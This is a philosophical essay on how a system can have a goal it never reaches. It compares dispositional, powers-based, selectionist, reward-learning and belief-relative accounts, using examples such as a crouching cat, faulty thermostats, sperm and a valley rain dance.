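A disposition is a property such as fragility or solubility, which a thing can have without ever showing it. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. On the simplest definition, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if exposed to it. Since the 1990s, philosophers have found counterexamples to this definition and to more careful versions of it.

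### Finks

C. B. Martin's 1994 counterexample is an electrical device he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. The electro-fink detects the touch and instantly cuts off the power. The wire was live until then, yet current would not have flowed from it. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition just when the disposition would have shown itself.

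Tugby imagines that the cat's owner would have offered it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and that the cat would have lost interest in the mouse. The cat would not have caught the mouse, but catching a mouse was still its goal while it crouched there. Similarly, the dog in the cave might have felt bitter cold when the door opened and decided to stay inside, but it had still been trying to get out.

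Lowell Nissen described similar cases in 1981, more than a decade before Martin. In one, someone has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, someone has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would quickly pull a muscle. The first person would abandon the goal, while the second might keep it and lose only the ability to reach it. Both cases are convincing, because we often try to do things that we would in fact give up on or fail at, and discovering this later doesn't show that we weren't trying.

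David Lewis proposed an amendment in 1997 to deal with finks. He noticed that they generally work by changing the intrinsic property that underlies an object's disposition. His definition is therefore about what would happen if the object kept that property long enough to respond. For the cat, the question is whether it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared and the cat had meanwhile kept certain psychological and physical properties.

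Specifying these properties as "wanting to catch a mouse" would be circular, but Lewis's definition requires only that some suitable intrinsic property exists. A reductionist, someone who wants to explain goals without appealing to purpose, could suppose that this property is a state of the cat's brain and leave the details to neuroscience. This is better than saying that the dog would have left the cave "if its goal had not changed", which uses the concept that the account is supposed to explain.

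However, Lewis's amendment doesn't cover every distraction. Suppose the cat would still have wanted the mouse but would have wanted the salmon more. Whatever state underlies its interest in mice would then have stayed the same, and the mouse would still have escaped.

### Antidotes and mimickers

An antidote prevents a disposition from showing without changing the thing that has it. The philosopher Alexander Bird gave the example of a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. Boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation. The pile keeps its intrinsic properties, so Lewis's amendment does not help.

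A mimicker has the opposite effect, making a thing behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that makes an irritating noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart if he heard it. So the dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

In a similar example from Ehring (1984), a bird of prey aims to kill but systematically misses its target and usually only wounds its prey. Tugby points out two ways to fill in the story. If strange shadows cast by the prey confuse the bird, the shadows resemble an antidote. But one can also treat the case as mimicry, because the bird regularly behaves as though its goal were to wound.

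The version with shadows is not very damaging to Woodfield's account. Without the shadows the bird would kill its prey, and it is natural to call them an obstacle. The case is harder if the fault lies in the bird, perhaps in the way its eyes guide its strike. We then have to imagine a bird with better eyes. But we could also imagine many other changes to the bird, including some that would make it miss altogether, and Woodfield has to explain why only the better eyes count as a repair. The obvious answer is that they would let the bird do what it was trying to do, but that answer presupposes the goal.

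Bedau's faulty thermostat, which is set to 20 °C but holds the room at 15 °C, is a simpler example of the same difficulty. Bending its metal strip one way would make the room settle at 20 °C, and bending it further would make the room settle at 25 °C. Both counterfactuals are true, but neither establishes which position of the strip is correct.

The strength of Ehring's case also depends on what the bird does next. If it keeps attacking injured prey until the prey dies or escapes, its behaviour still suggests that its goal is to kill. If it loses interest as soon as it draws blood, and would do so in any circumstances, it isn't obvious that killing is its goal. Ehring can stipulate that it is, but something other than the bird's present behaviour would have to make the stipulation true.

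Scheffler's cat also raises the problem of mimicry. The cat would have gone to a bowl of cream if someone had put one within its reach. It was not crouching at the hole to get cream, but the counterfactual about cream is as true as the one about a mouse. So a goal can't be just any outcome the cat would have reached given the opportunity.

It seems right that the cream would have given the cat a new goal, but this reply again uses the concept of a goal. We can instead ask what the crouching depends on. The cat would probably leave if someone blocked the hole or removed the smell of mice, whereas locking away all the cream in the house would make no difference. This counterfactual test distinguishes the mouse from the cream without mentioning goals. It wouldn't distinguish a mouse from a vole living in the same hole, but perhaps the cat's goal is no more specific than catching whatever small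 animal comes out.

### "Unless something gets in the way"

Woodfield mentioned obstacles because he knew that his account had to exclude whatever would frustrate the goal. Tugby objects that there are only two ways to explain what an obstacle is, and neither is satisfactory. One could list all the obstacles, but the list for a cat trying to catch a mouse would include salmon, injury, earthquakes and indefinitely many other things. Or one could define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, but then Woodfield would be claiming only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

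That statement is true, but one could say the same of any outcome. A marble on a table would reach the Moon if nothing prevented it, provided gravity and the lack of a rocket count as obstacles. On this account, everything would have every goal. Woodfield's reference to the variancy does not prevent this, since Braithwaite had already defined the variancy by the outcome in question. Appealing to "ideal" conditions does not help either because, as Tugby argues, one would need to know the dog's goal to say which conditions are ideal for it.

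The objection is weaker for simple systems. For the heater, we can state the suitable conditions exactly: the power is on, the parts are intact, and the air outdoors is colder than the setting by no more than 10 degrees. This list isn't trivial and doesn't mention a goal, but in giving it we assume that we know which state of the heater counts as intact. For cats and dogs, nobody can give a complete list even of the outside conditions, and a reductionist has to hope that a rough list is good enough.

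Tugby also asks what makes the counterfactuals true. Perhaps the dog would have left the cave because leaving was its goal, in which case the counterfactual can't be what gives it the goal. For the heater, the position of the dial, the construction of the switch and the laws of physics determine what would happen in the room in different weather. A reductionist will say that the dog's brain and body likewise determine what the dog would do, though in a far more complicated way.

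### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby concludes instead that having a goal is a real property of a system and that we can't explain it without appealing to purpose. Many philosophers now say something similar about dispositions, which they call "powers". On their view, a glass would break if dropped because it is fragile, and its fragility doesn't consist in facts about what would happen.

Tugby takes the details from a theory that Nick Kroll published in 2017. According to Kroll, to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end. Salt is soluble because it is in a state directed at dissolving when in water. Once something activates the disposition, the salt either dissolves immediately or begins a process that would end in its dissolving if uninterrupted. Kroll applies this to all dispositions, so even an electron's charge has an end in this sense. Tugby reserves the word "goal"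 for the ends of powers that are plastic and persistent. A marble's roundness is directed at rolling, but a marble pushed off course does not correct its path, so rolling is not its goal.

This view allows for failure, because a thing can have a power without ever exercising it. Salt that never gets wet is still soluble. Likewise, the cat's power would be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse ever appeared. The view also explains why the goal can remain when one counterfactual is false, since having a power doesn't guarantee success.

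It is less clear whether the appeal to what would have happened explains how a system comes to have one goal and not another. It may be like the answer of the would-be doctor in a play by Molière, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The joke is slightly unfair, since the answer does place the cause in the opium and rule out coincidence. But it doesn't explain what about opium causes sleep.

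On the powers view, the three heaters have powers directed at 15 °C, 20 °C and 30 °C respectively. An engineer who knows how the dials and switches work can already predict what temperature each room would reach in any weather. Adding that a heater's state is directed at a temperature doesn't improve the predictions, and the direction seems to depend entirely on the dial. Tugby would reply that a power can depend on physical details without being reducible to them, and that sciences such as biology need properties above the level of physics. Biologists would indeed learn little about why a cat is crouching from a list of molecular movements. That gives them a good reason to talk about goals, but it doesn't show that directedness is a basic feature of the world.

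The cat is also a difficult case for accounts based on powers, because it has powers to catch mice, catch birds and reach cream, and all of them are plastic and persistent. Tugby distinguishes latent powers from active ones, comparing them to a missile in its bay and a missile in flight. A defender could say that only the mouse-catching power is active while the cat crouches. Since there is no mouse, something else must activate that power, presumably the cat's hunger and the smell at the hole. A reductionist would have used the same facts to rule out cream as the cat's goal.

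The overshooting machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described is a problem for Kroll's principle. If its swings continued without interruption, the machine would not end up pointing at the light, so by Kroll's principle the swings aren't directed at the light. A defender could count the excessive strength of the corrections as interference from inside the machine. Tugby allows for internal interference, and says Ehring's bird could have the power to kill despite it, given the right anatomy and psychology. But the defender then has to say which of the machine's features belong to the power and which interfere with it. Woodfield's account faced much the same problem, because it needed a way to tell a repair from other changes.

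David Manley and Ryan Wasserman also object, Tugby reports, that we understand Kroll's primitive directedness no better than we understand dispositions. David Armstrong found it puzzling that a thing could "point" to an event that never happens. Tugby answers Armstrong by distinguishing types from particular events. If salt stays dry forever, its solubility is directed at dissolving as a type, since there is no particular dissolving for it to be directed at. Tugby follows Plato in holding that types exist whether or not anything belongs to them.

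Followers of Aristotle usually hold instead that a type exists only if it has at least one instance. Tugby argues that they would have to deny that anything was soluble in a world where nothing ever dissolved. If the same reasoning applies to goals, nothing can have a certain goal unless something, somewhere, reaches a goal of that type at some time, which is a very weak success requirement. Tugby regards the result as a drawback, but some Aristotelians deny that their view has trouble with powers that nothing ever exercises.

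Plato's types give a missed goal something to be directed at, but they don't determine which goal a system has. On this view, room temperatures of 15, 20 and 30 °C all exist as types, whatever the heater is set to.

### What a reductionist can still say

A reductionist can accept the comparison with dispositions and say that to have a goal is to have a certain complicated disposition. As Tugby notes, some philosophers have read Nagel's theory in this way. Philosophers have struggled to define solubility by counterfactuals, but chemists still don't doubt that salt is soluble or that its structure explains why. The reductionist could therefore take dispositions for granted. Finks and antidotes would then be a problem for anyone who wants to define dispositions, but they wouldn't show that goals need anything more than dispositions. The reductionist's remaining disagreement with Tugby would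 be about whether dispositions themselves have ends, including those of inanimate things like salt.

This seems to be the strongest reply to the argument from finks and antidotes, but it leaves open which of a system's many dispositions gives it its goal. There are at least two ways to be more specific.

One approach builds on a 2008 proposal by Manley and Wasserman, which Tugby considers among the more promising. They suggest that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. On this view, the cat would catch the mouse in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which one appeared. The approach doesn't have to list obstacles such as an owner with salmon, because such owners appear in few of these cases.

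This brings back something like the frequency requirement, though the successes need only be possible. A "suitable" proportion can be low. Lions usually miss, and it would be enough for a lion to catch its prey more often than an animal running about at random. But if Ehring's bird never kills and the overshooting machine never hits the light, any proportion above zero will exclude them. Tugby also notes that critics have raised another worry about triviality. Such a worry could arise if "suitable" just means whatever proportion gives the right answer.

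The other way is to ask where a system's corrections would stop, whether or not they would ever get it there. The heater set to 200 °C would switch off if its sensor reached 200 °C, even though it would burn out long before the room got that hot. The overshooting machine turns towards the light from either side and would make no correction if it pointed straight at the light. Both can therefore have goals they would never reach if left to themselves. A heater stuck on wouldn't switch off at any temperature, so it doesn't have a temperature as its goal.

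This condition is much weaker than Woodfield's, and it suits machines that measure an error and respond to it. It is less useful for the cat, which would stop crouching if it caught a mouse but also if it saw some cream or heard a loud noise. It also doesn't exclude the marble in a bowl, since nothing pushes the marble at the bottom, and gravity brings it back from either side. A reductionist would need another reason to deny that the marble has a goal.

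It also fails to deal with malfunction, since it makes 15 °C the goal of Bedau's faulty thermostat. Adams could reply that the dial represents the goal and the switch fails to match it. Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat can literally represent a temperature, and suspects that the idea of representation already involves purpose. In any case, the dial stands for 20 °C because the manufacturer printed that number next to it, and a bird has no such label. A referee suggested to Tugby that past events might determine an animal's current goal, since goals of that kind may have been reached when natural selection was shaping the behaviour. Tugby thinks this is worth exploring but couldn't be a complete solution, because not every function is a product of natural selection.

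## Accounts that place success in the past

If a fault in its eyes prevents Ehring's bird of prey from ever killing, nothing about the bird today determines which change to its eyes would be a repair, but its ancestry may. Perhaps its ancestors killed what they struck at, and birds that strike this way exist because those kills fed the ancestors and their young. A repair is then a change that would make the bird's strikes kill, as its ancestors' strikes did. On this view, the bird's goal is to kill, even if it never does.

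Accounts of this kind still require success, but it can be the past success of other animals. They also make missed goals less puzzling. Ruth Millikan notes in *Naturalizing Intentionality* that an unfulfilled intention seems to be related to a fact that doesn't exist. On these accounts, the bird is related to its ancestors' kills, which did happen.

### Two formulas and an amendment

The idea developed from a formula that doesn't mention the past. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on feedback) proposed that behaviour is directed at an end when it occurs because it is required for that end. On this account, the salmon turns left at the fork in the river because it must turn left to reach its stream.

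In 1976 Larry Wright replaced "is required for" in Taylor's formula with "tends to bring about". In Wright's version, an animal does B for the sake of G when B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. The change matters when there is more than one way to reach the goal. A rabbit chased by a fox doesn't need to run to the left-hand of two burrows if the other would do as well. But running there tends to save it, so Wright's formula covers the case and Taylor's, read strictly, does not. Taylor's formula does cover buying a lottery ticket, since nobody can win without one. Wright's does not, because buying a ticket hardly tends to bring about a win, unless "tends to" means only "makes more likely".

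Neither formula works well for goals that are out of reach. Nissen (1983), in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objected that Wright cannot account for "unrequired behavior directed toward impossible goals". The objection is limited to unrequired behavior because some behavior is required even for an impossible goal. If a prospector wants gold from a hill that has none, breaking into the hill is still required, because there is no other way to get gold out of a hill. Using dynamite isn't required, because a pick would do, and it doesn't tend to produce gold from this hill either. Yet the prospector is using dynamite to get gold.

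It is also unclear how anything can happen *because* it tends to have a certain result. Millikan argued that the "because" has to refer to the past. The salmon swims upriver now because swimming upriver took earlier salmon to places where they could breed. Wright rejected this amendment. Millikan replied, in a passage quoted in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (Koons 1998), that Wright hadn't explained how a truth about the present case could cause something to be so now.

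Koons sides with Wright. Koons thinks it is a timeless fact about how causes work that swimming upriver tends to take salmon home, and that such facts can help to explain what happens now. Having a goal would then not depend on the past. But the tendency belongs to salmon in general, in the usual conditions, so Koons has to specify which salmon and which conditions count. Counterfactual accounts face the same problem. It is easier for Millikan, for whom the relevant conditions are those in which earlier salmon succeeded.

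Wright's formula is also too broad. In one case Koons discusses, ice in a crack in a rock keeps the crack open, and the ice remains because the crack stays open. The ice is there because of what it does, but it isn't there for the sake of anything. Millikan's version can exclude this case.

### How selection supplies an end

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) says, roughly, that a thing has F as its "proper function", meaning a function of its own, if it exists because earlier things did F, and if it is a copy of those things and shares the features that helped them do it. The salmon's drive to swim upriver is a genetic copy of drives that took its ancestors to breeding grounds. Millikan's later paper *Biofunctions* adds that the copied feature must have won out over actual competitors. The ice meets neither requirement, since it isn't a copy of anything and had no competitors.

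This definition allows for malfunction, since the thing itself need not be capable of doing F. It also allows for bad luck, so a courtship display that attracts nobody is still for attracting a mate. Millikan distinguishes things that fail because they are malformed from things that fail "through no abnormality of their own", because the conditions that helped their ancestors are missing. The salmon at the dry stream is an example of the second kind.

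Millikan offers her definition of function as a theory of purpose too. She argues that conscious purposes have proper functions that match what the person has in mind.

David Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, applies the idea directly to desires. Wanting chocolate leads to eating it, but also to spending money and putting on weight, so the object of a desire can't be just any effect the desire has. Papineau identifies the object with the effect that led some past process of selection to favour the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type. The process may be natural selection or learning, as when a pigeon presses a bar because pressing it has brought food before.

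Natural selection favours whatever passes on genes, but Papineau argues that it gave our ancestors simpler aims, such as warmth and sex, rather than making every desire a desire for descendants. Working out which action would leave the most descendants would have overtaxed their brains, and the simpler aims usually served the same end. People keep eating chocolate even when they know it does nothing for their reproduction, which is good evidence that they have such aims.

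### How rare success can be

Suppose that an attempt uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and yields 5,000 units when it succeeds. A thousand attempts use 1,000 units and bring in 5,000 on average, a gain of 4 units per attempt. If extra energy means extra offspring, selection favours animals that make the attempt over animals that do nothing. In general, it does so whenever the chance of success multiplied by the energy a success yields exceeds the energy an attempt uses.

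| How often an attempt succeeds | Average gain per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 |
| Never | −1 |

An animal that makes 100 attempts in its life, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, has about a 90 per cent chance of never succeeding. Selection can therefore maintain a behaviour that never succeeds for about nine in ten of the animals that attempt it. If selection can supply goals at all, this refutes the frequency requirement.

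The sum leaves out alternatives and chance. If the animal could have gained 5 by spending the same unit of effort on grazing, selection would favour grazing. A new mutation that starts in one animal may well die out before its first success. These complications concern how much success is needed to beat the alternatives, but neither requires success to be frequent.

In the bottom row, there are no successes, so each attempt is a pure loss. The behaviour might survive for a while by chance, or as a side effect of something useful, but selection wouldn't have kept it for the sake of that end. Millikan accordingly sets a weak success requirement, that a trait must have made a difference to survival or reproduction for "at least some ancestors".

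Millikan's example of rare success is the sperm. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, an average human ejaculate contains about 250 million sperm. Normally at most one fertilises an egg, and usually none does, so the success rate is below one in 250 million. But sperm swim as they do because some earlier sperm reached eggs.

One could try to save the frequency requirement by counting only a sperm's direct ancestors. All of them succeeded, since the man who produced the sperm and each of his forefathers began as a fertilised egg. But anything reproduction depends on has a perfect record when counted this way, however badly it usually works. One could instead count whole ejaculates, since pregnancy rates fall when an ejaculate contains fewer than 100 million sperm. This raises the success rate considerably, but only by assigning the function to the ejaculate instead of the individual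 sperm.

### Goals learned from reward

Learning can do within one life what selection does over many generations. Fred Dretske suggested in 1988, roughly, that the object of a desire is the result that reinforces behaviour, making the animal more likely to do the same thing when the desire returns. Papineau objects that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, without coming to want visits to the shop for their own sake. A creature that can work out how to get chocolate doesn't need to develop a separate desire for the means. The objection seems weaker than he takes it to be, because a habit of going to the shop when one wants chocolate would be enough to count as reinforcement, and that habit is common.

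In 2014, Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder based a theory of desire on the brain's reward system. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, this system keeps comparing the reward it receives with the reward it predicted. A better result than predicted strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and a worse result weakens that behaviour. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, to want something for its own sake is for the reward system to treat it as a reward, meaning something that sets off this kind of learning. In their example, Juan, a beginner at dancing, moves back in step with his partner, who smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or something it signified, such as approval.

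The theory doesn't strictly require past success. People keep their desires while they sleep, so Schroeder takes a desire to be a lasting feature of the reward system, which is organised so that a representation of the desired thing would contribute to a reward signal if it occurred. Pober gives the example of Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and expects to hate them. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. If wanting something means having a reward system organised to find it rewarding, Marge apparently wanted frog legs all along, which is hard to believe.

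Pober therefore identifies desire with the prediction that something will be rewarding. The reward system bases its predictions on values it has recorded for kinds of things the animal has encountered, so desires usually come from past success. But the predictions can be wrong. On Pober's reading of the evidence, addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from a drug than it delivers, so a person can keep wanting something that is never as rewarding as predicted.

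Failing to get a thing also differs from getting it and being disappointed. Suppose a rat values a food pellet at 10 and has learned that one lever press in ten delivers one, so a press is worth 1 on average. If the pellets stop coming, the rat should lower its estimate of the odds and press less, but it has learned nothing bad about pellets. Laboratory tests of learned goals use this difference. Because of it, a goal acquired through reward could outlast any number of failures to reach it.

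### Goals that no ancestor reached

In 1960 some people wanted to stand on the Moon. Nobody had yet done this, so it could not have helped anyone's ancestors leave more children. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* (2006) lists such novel desires among the challenges that face theories like Millikan's but not their rivals.

Millikan answers with the other half of her definition, which says that a thing can also have a function because of what produced it. If a mechanism has the function of achieving F, and normally does so by producing things of a certain sort, then a thing it produces in this way has F as a "derived" proper function. For example, a cuttlefish changes its skin to match the seabed. If it settles on a seabed with a pattern that no cuttlefish has met before, its skin pattern will also be new, but it will still have the function of blending in with that seabed. The new pattern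 inherits this function from the mechanism that produced it, which has a long history of successful matches. Millikan extends this account to explicit human purposes, and to the things people do and make in pursuit of them.

The extension to human desires is less straightforward than the cuttlefish case. A simple rule connects the cuttlefish's skin to the seabed, and that rule explains what each new pattern is for. No equally simple rule connects the Moon to whatever produces human desires. One way to fill the gap is to treat a desire as a combination of concepts. Papineau gives an account of this kind for beliefs, and thinks that most of it applies to desires. People had already thought successfully about the Moon and about standing on things. If the concepts got their meaning from those earlier successes, the desire to stand on the Moon could have a definite object before anyone had done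 anything like it. The success requirement would then apply to the concepts that make up the desire rather than to the goal.

Koons raises two similar cases against Millikan, the second harder to answer than the first. In the first, a newly invented widget does exactly what its inventor planned. Koons says that on Millikan's account the widget has no function until its success leads people to make more like it. Derived functions seem to answer this, because the inventor's purpose can give the widget a function from the start. The second case is a new adaptation. The first animal to make the attempt that uses 1 unit and sometimes yields 5,000 behaves just as its descendants will, yet on Millikan's account its attempts aren't for anything, because none has yet succeeded. Millikan could reply that a mutation seldom creates a whole behaviour from nothing, and that the animal's hunger and its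 ability to approach food have long histories. The animal may therefore have the goal of eating, even if this way of pursuing it has no function yet.

Koons also objects that, on these accounts, functions never lapse once acquired, so the sightless eyes of cave fish are still for seeing. A defender can avoid this by counting only fairly recent selection, as Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994. On this view, if a behaviour continues for thousands of generations after it last succeeded, at some point it stops being a failed attempt at its goal and becomes a leftover.

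### A creature with no past

If scattered molecules happened to form an exact copy of you, and the copy scratched its arm, Millikan accepts that on her theory the scratching would have no proper function and the copy's heart wouldn't be for pumping blood. She compares the copy to fool's gold. Her definition is meant to work as chemists' definitions do, by identifying what underlies the signs people go by. In the real world, anything as well organised as a human body has a history of selection, so good organisation is a sign of purpose, much as turning litmus paper red is a sign of an acid. On her theory, though, a thing gets its purpose from that history and not from its organisation.

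Papineau concedes that most philosophers find this result absurd and that it counts against the theory. But he thinks a successful scientific account can overrule such reactions. He gives the example of the molecular account of liquids, which corrects the everyday judgment that glass isn't a liquid.

The comparison with gold is weak in one respect, because fool's gold is made of something different from gold, whereas the copy differs from you only in its past. Whatever in your nerves and muscles explains how you scratch also explains how the copy scratches. A critic can therefore accept chemistry as the right model and conclude that goals depend on present structure. Millikan would answer that present structure explains how scratching works but not why there are creatures that scratch. That is true, and it is a good reason to mention history when explaining where goals come from, but a weaker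 reason to say that a creature without that history has no goals.

The copy's condition might not last long. If scratching relieves the itch and so makes the copy scratch more readily next time, the copy has begun to acquire a learned goal, according to Papineau's theory. According to the reward theories, it had desires from its first moment, because its reward system is organised like yours.

### One history, several goals

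Past successes can be as ambiguous as present behaviour. Papineau imagines a woman who keeps wanting to visit a certain spot in a park without knowing why. She might be drawn by the flowers or by the restful atmosphere. He holds that there is a fact about which effect of her earlier visits preserved the desire, and that this effect is what she wants, even if we could not identify it using everyday psychology.

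This is convincing if only one of the two made a difference. Selection can distinguish between effects that always occur together, because sometimes only one of them has any causal influence. If the quiet soothed her and the flowers did nothing, she goes for the quiet. But both may have helped, or one may have led to the other, as dim water probably led to safety for the ancestors of Wright's plankton.

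Millikan thinks history gives most traits a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next. A sperm, for example, swims, reaches the egg, fertilises it and so helps to produce a child. A theory of functions can allow this, but a theory of goals has to identify which member of the series the animal is directed at. The animal's present organisation can help identify it. If the plankton stop descending once the water is dim enough, whether or not fish are about, dim water is the better candidate for their goal, although safety is the reason they have it. History would then supply the standard of correct working, which present organisation couldn't do for Ehring's bird, and present organisation would determine which of the historical functions is the goal.

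A mistake infants make shows why the choice isn't always easy. Barandiaran and Rama describe the usual experiment in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. An adult hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there at least three times. The adult then hides the toy at B in full view, but after a few seconds' delay the infant reaches for A again. In the earlier reaches, the infant both touched A and got the toy, so the record alone fits either goal. It seems more natural to say that the infant wants the toy and a habit is misdirecting the search, but evidence for that would have to come from what the infant does on finding nothing at A.

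### The demand that failure be possible

Barandiaran and Rama argue that an account of goals must leave room for error. Researchers in several fields define a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system moves from many starting points. Barandiaran and Rama object that a system then can't miss its goal, since wherever it ends up is by definition an attractor. Every living thing ends up dead, so the main goal of life would be to die. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, likewise treat the possibility of error as integral to goal-directedness. They apply this even to blood clotting, which can fail to occur after an injury or can occur without one and block an artery.

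A theory can require both past success and the possibility of failure, since a behaviour that has succeeded before can still fail. Millikan's theory involves both. Selection favours a trait over its rivals only if some of those rivals did worse, so the history that gives a trait its function includes failures as well as successes.

Possible failure has to mean more than possibly not reaching an end state, though. Glue would stop a marble from reaching the bottom of a bowl, but the stuck marble hasn't failed at anything. Barandiaran and Rama therefore look at how failure affects the system. An agent that misses its goal typically tries again with some adjustment, tries another method, or gives up and turns to something else that makes sense given its other goals. A soldier in shock who keeps pulling the trigger of an empty gun is blindly repeating a movement, which they don't count as goal-directed.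 By this standard, it is doubtful that a sperm has a goal, because a sperm that misses the egg does nothing about it. It would still have a function on Millikan's account.

Taken literally, the demand may be too strong. A being whose every wish came true at once could surely still wish for one thing and not another. The argument about attractors supports the weaker claim that a state can't be the goal simply because the system arrives there.

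Barandiaran and Rama are clear that a goal need not be reachable. They describe a migrating bird that heads for a breeding ground that a changed climate has made useless, and a musician who trains to play in a concert hall that no longer exists. They want to explain such cases by the agent's present organisation, in which habits and goals support one another, without appealing to evolutionary history. Yet they say that the bird is drawn to the "historically relevant location", which is a description that refers to the past. They could reply that the bird's navigation system picks out the place now, whatever happened in the past. That reply works while the system is sound. But if a fault sent the bird fifty miles to one side every year, its present steering would pick out the wrong place, and they would need to find something else in the bird's organisation that still favoured the old one.

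## Success if the agent's beliefs were true

Every summer the people of a dry valley dance because they believe it pleases a spirit who will send rain within three days. Rain has never followed a dance. They know what rain is, because it falls every winter, and they can see that it hasn't come. It still seems right to say that they are dancing for rain.

The rain dance has no record of bringing rain, so past success can't explain why rain is its goal. Imagining the obstacles away doesn't help much either, since the dance fails because dancing doesn't cause rain, not because something blocks it. But the dancers believe that dancing causes rain, and several philosophers have used an agent's beliefs to specify the conditions under which its behaviour would succeed.

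### Stalnaker's definition

In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker proposed that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were all true. The dancers meet this condition, because dancing would tend to bring rain if a spirit did answer dances with rain. The dance fails because there is no such spirit. Since the false belief explains the failure, nothing need be wrong with the goal or the dancing.

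The definition has to mention beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) also considers a simpler definition, on which to desire something is just to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. By that definition, someone who tends to stutter would desire to stutter, and the dancers would desire the dust and sore feet that their dancing produces, but not rain.

Even taking beliefs into account, we have to look at more than a single action to tell what an agent wants. The dancers believe, correctly, that dancing makes their feet sore, so dancing would also tend to produce sore feet if their beliefs were true. But they avoid other ways of getting sore feet and would happily dance on softer ground, which shows that they don't want sore feet.

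Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player raises a related problem. The player believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and out of nerves serves exactly that way. A belief about an outcome has led to the action that produces it, but the player doesn't want to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire has the function of bringing about its object, whereas a belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them. This reply handles the case, but it relies on functions, which many philosophers explain by the history of the thing that has them.

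### Ramsey's chicken and the two unknowns

Frank Ramsey had suggested a similar account of belief in 1927. His example was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous, so Ramsey thought one could call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay points out in *Success semantics* (2012) that Ramsey meant this to apply only to simple beliefs, not to those people put into words.

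J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, in a theory now known as success semantics. According to Whyte, a belief is true under whatever condition would guarantee that the actions it leads to satisfy the desires behind them. The dancers want rain, and their dancing would be guaranteed to satisfy that desire if dancing brought rain, so they believe that dancing brings rain. The success that gives their belief its content is entirely hypothetical.

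An action usually depends on several beliefs. The dancers also think that the spirit lives on the eastern hill, so they face that way. The same belief leads people to leave food on the hill and graze their goats elsewhere. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) explains how Whyte would isolate this belief. We work out what would have to be true for each of these actions to succeed, and the condition they share is that the spirit lives on the hill.

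A more serious difficulty is that Whyte explains beliefs by the desires they help to satisfy, while Stalnaker explains desires by what would happen if the beliefs were true. Papineau, in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the valley people wanted their ancestors to rest in peace and believed that dancing would bring this about. They would dance just as they do now, and if their belief were true, dancing would tend to give the ancestors peace. The same holds for any outcome X, as long as we pair a desire for X with a belief that dancing brings X. Conditional success therefore excludes nothing until something else fixes the desire or the belief.

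Whyte tried to settle what some desires are for first. He proposed, roughly, that the object of a basic desire is whatever would both end the desire and reinforce the behaviour that led to it. The reinforcement condition improves on Bertrand Russell's definition, because a blow that ends a child's appetite doesn't encourage the child to beg again. But Papineau notes that getting what one wants can strengthen a desire, as with salted peanuts, and that failing to get it can end one, as with sour grapes. Papineau's own account relies on selection.

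Fakes are also a problem. Shojaeenejad observes that imitation chocolate that tastes right can end a desire for real chocolate and reinforce the behaviour that led to eating the imitation. In the valley, someone could hide on a roof after a dance and spray water over the village. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, distinguishes a satisfied desire from a satisfied person. The spray would satisfy the dancers, but not their desire for rain. If rain fell at night and dried before anyone woke, it would satisfy the desire but leave the dancers as unhappy as before.

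Shojaeenejad's solution is to start with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, which fake chocolate satisfies as well as real chocolate. One then uses these desires to work out the simplest beliefs, uses those beliefs to work out further desires, and so on. In this process, a desire for rain would come long after a desire to stop feeling thirsty.

### One dance, several explanations

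Jonathan Bennett put more emphasis on working out what an agent believes. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett 1990) considers an animal that climbs a tree. Perhaps it wants warmth and thinks there is a fire up there, or it wants food and thinks the treetop is edible. To choose between such pairs, Bennett assumes that an animal's beliefs depend in a regular way on what it sees, hears and smells. He also assumes that its desires change either slowly or for observable reasons, as hunger does after a meal. An observer then looks for one account of the animal's beliefs and desires that fits its behaviour on many occasions.

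A single dance therefore reveals little about the valley, but many years of observation could reveal a good deal. Four explanations lead to different expectations, other things being equal:

| What the dancers want | In an unusually wet summer | After a deep well waters the crops | When a bitter quarrel breaks out in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, as water for the crops | No dance | No more dances | No dance |
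| Rain, as a sign of the spirit's favour | No dance | They still dance each summer | No dance |
| Peace for their ancestors | They dance | They still dance each summer | No dance |
| Unity in the village | They dance | They still dance each summer | They may dance then too |

These tests don't require the dance to work. They aren't decisive, though, because the dancers may want several of these things at once, and they might dance in a wet summer out of gratitude.

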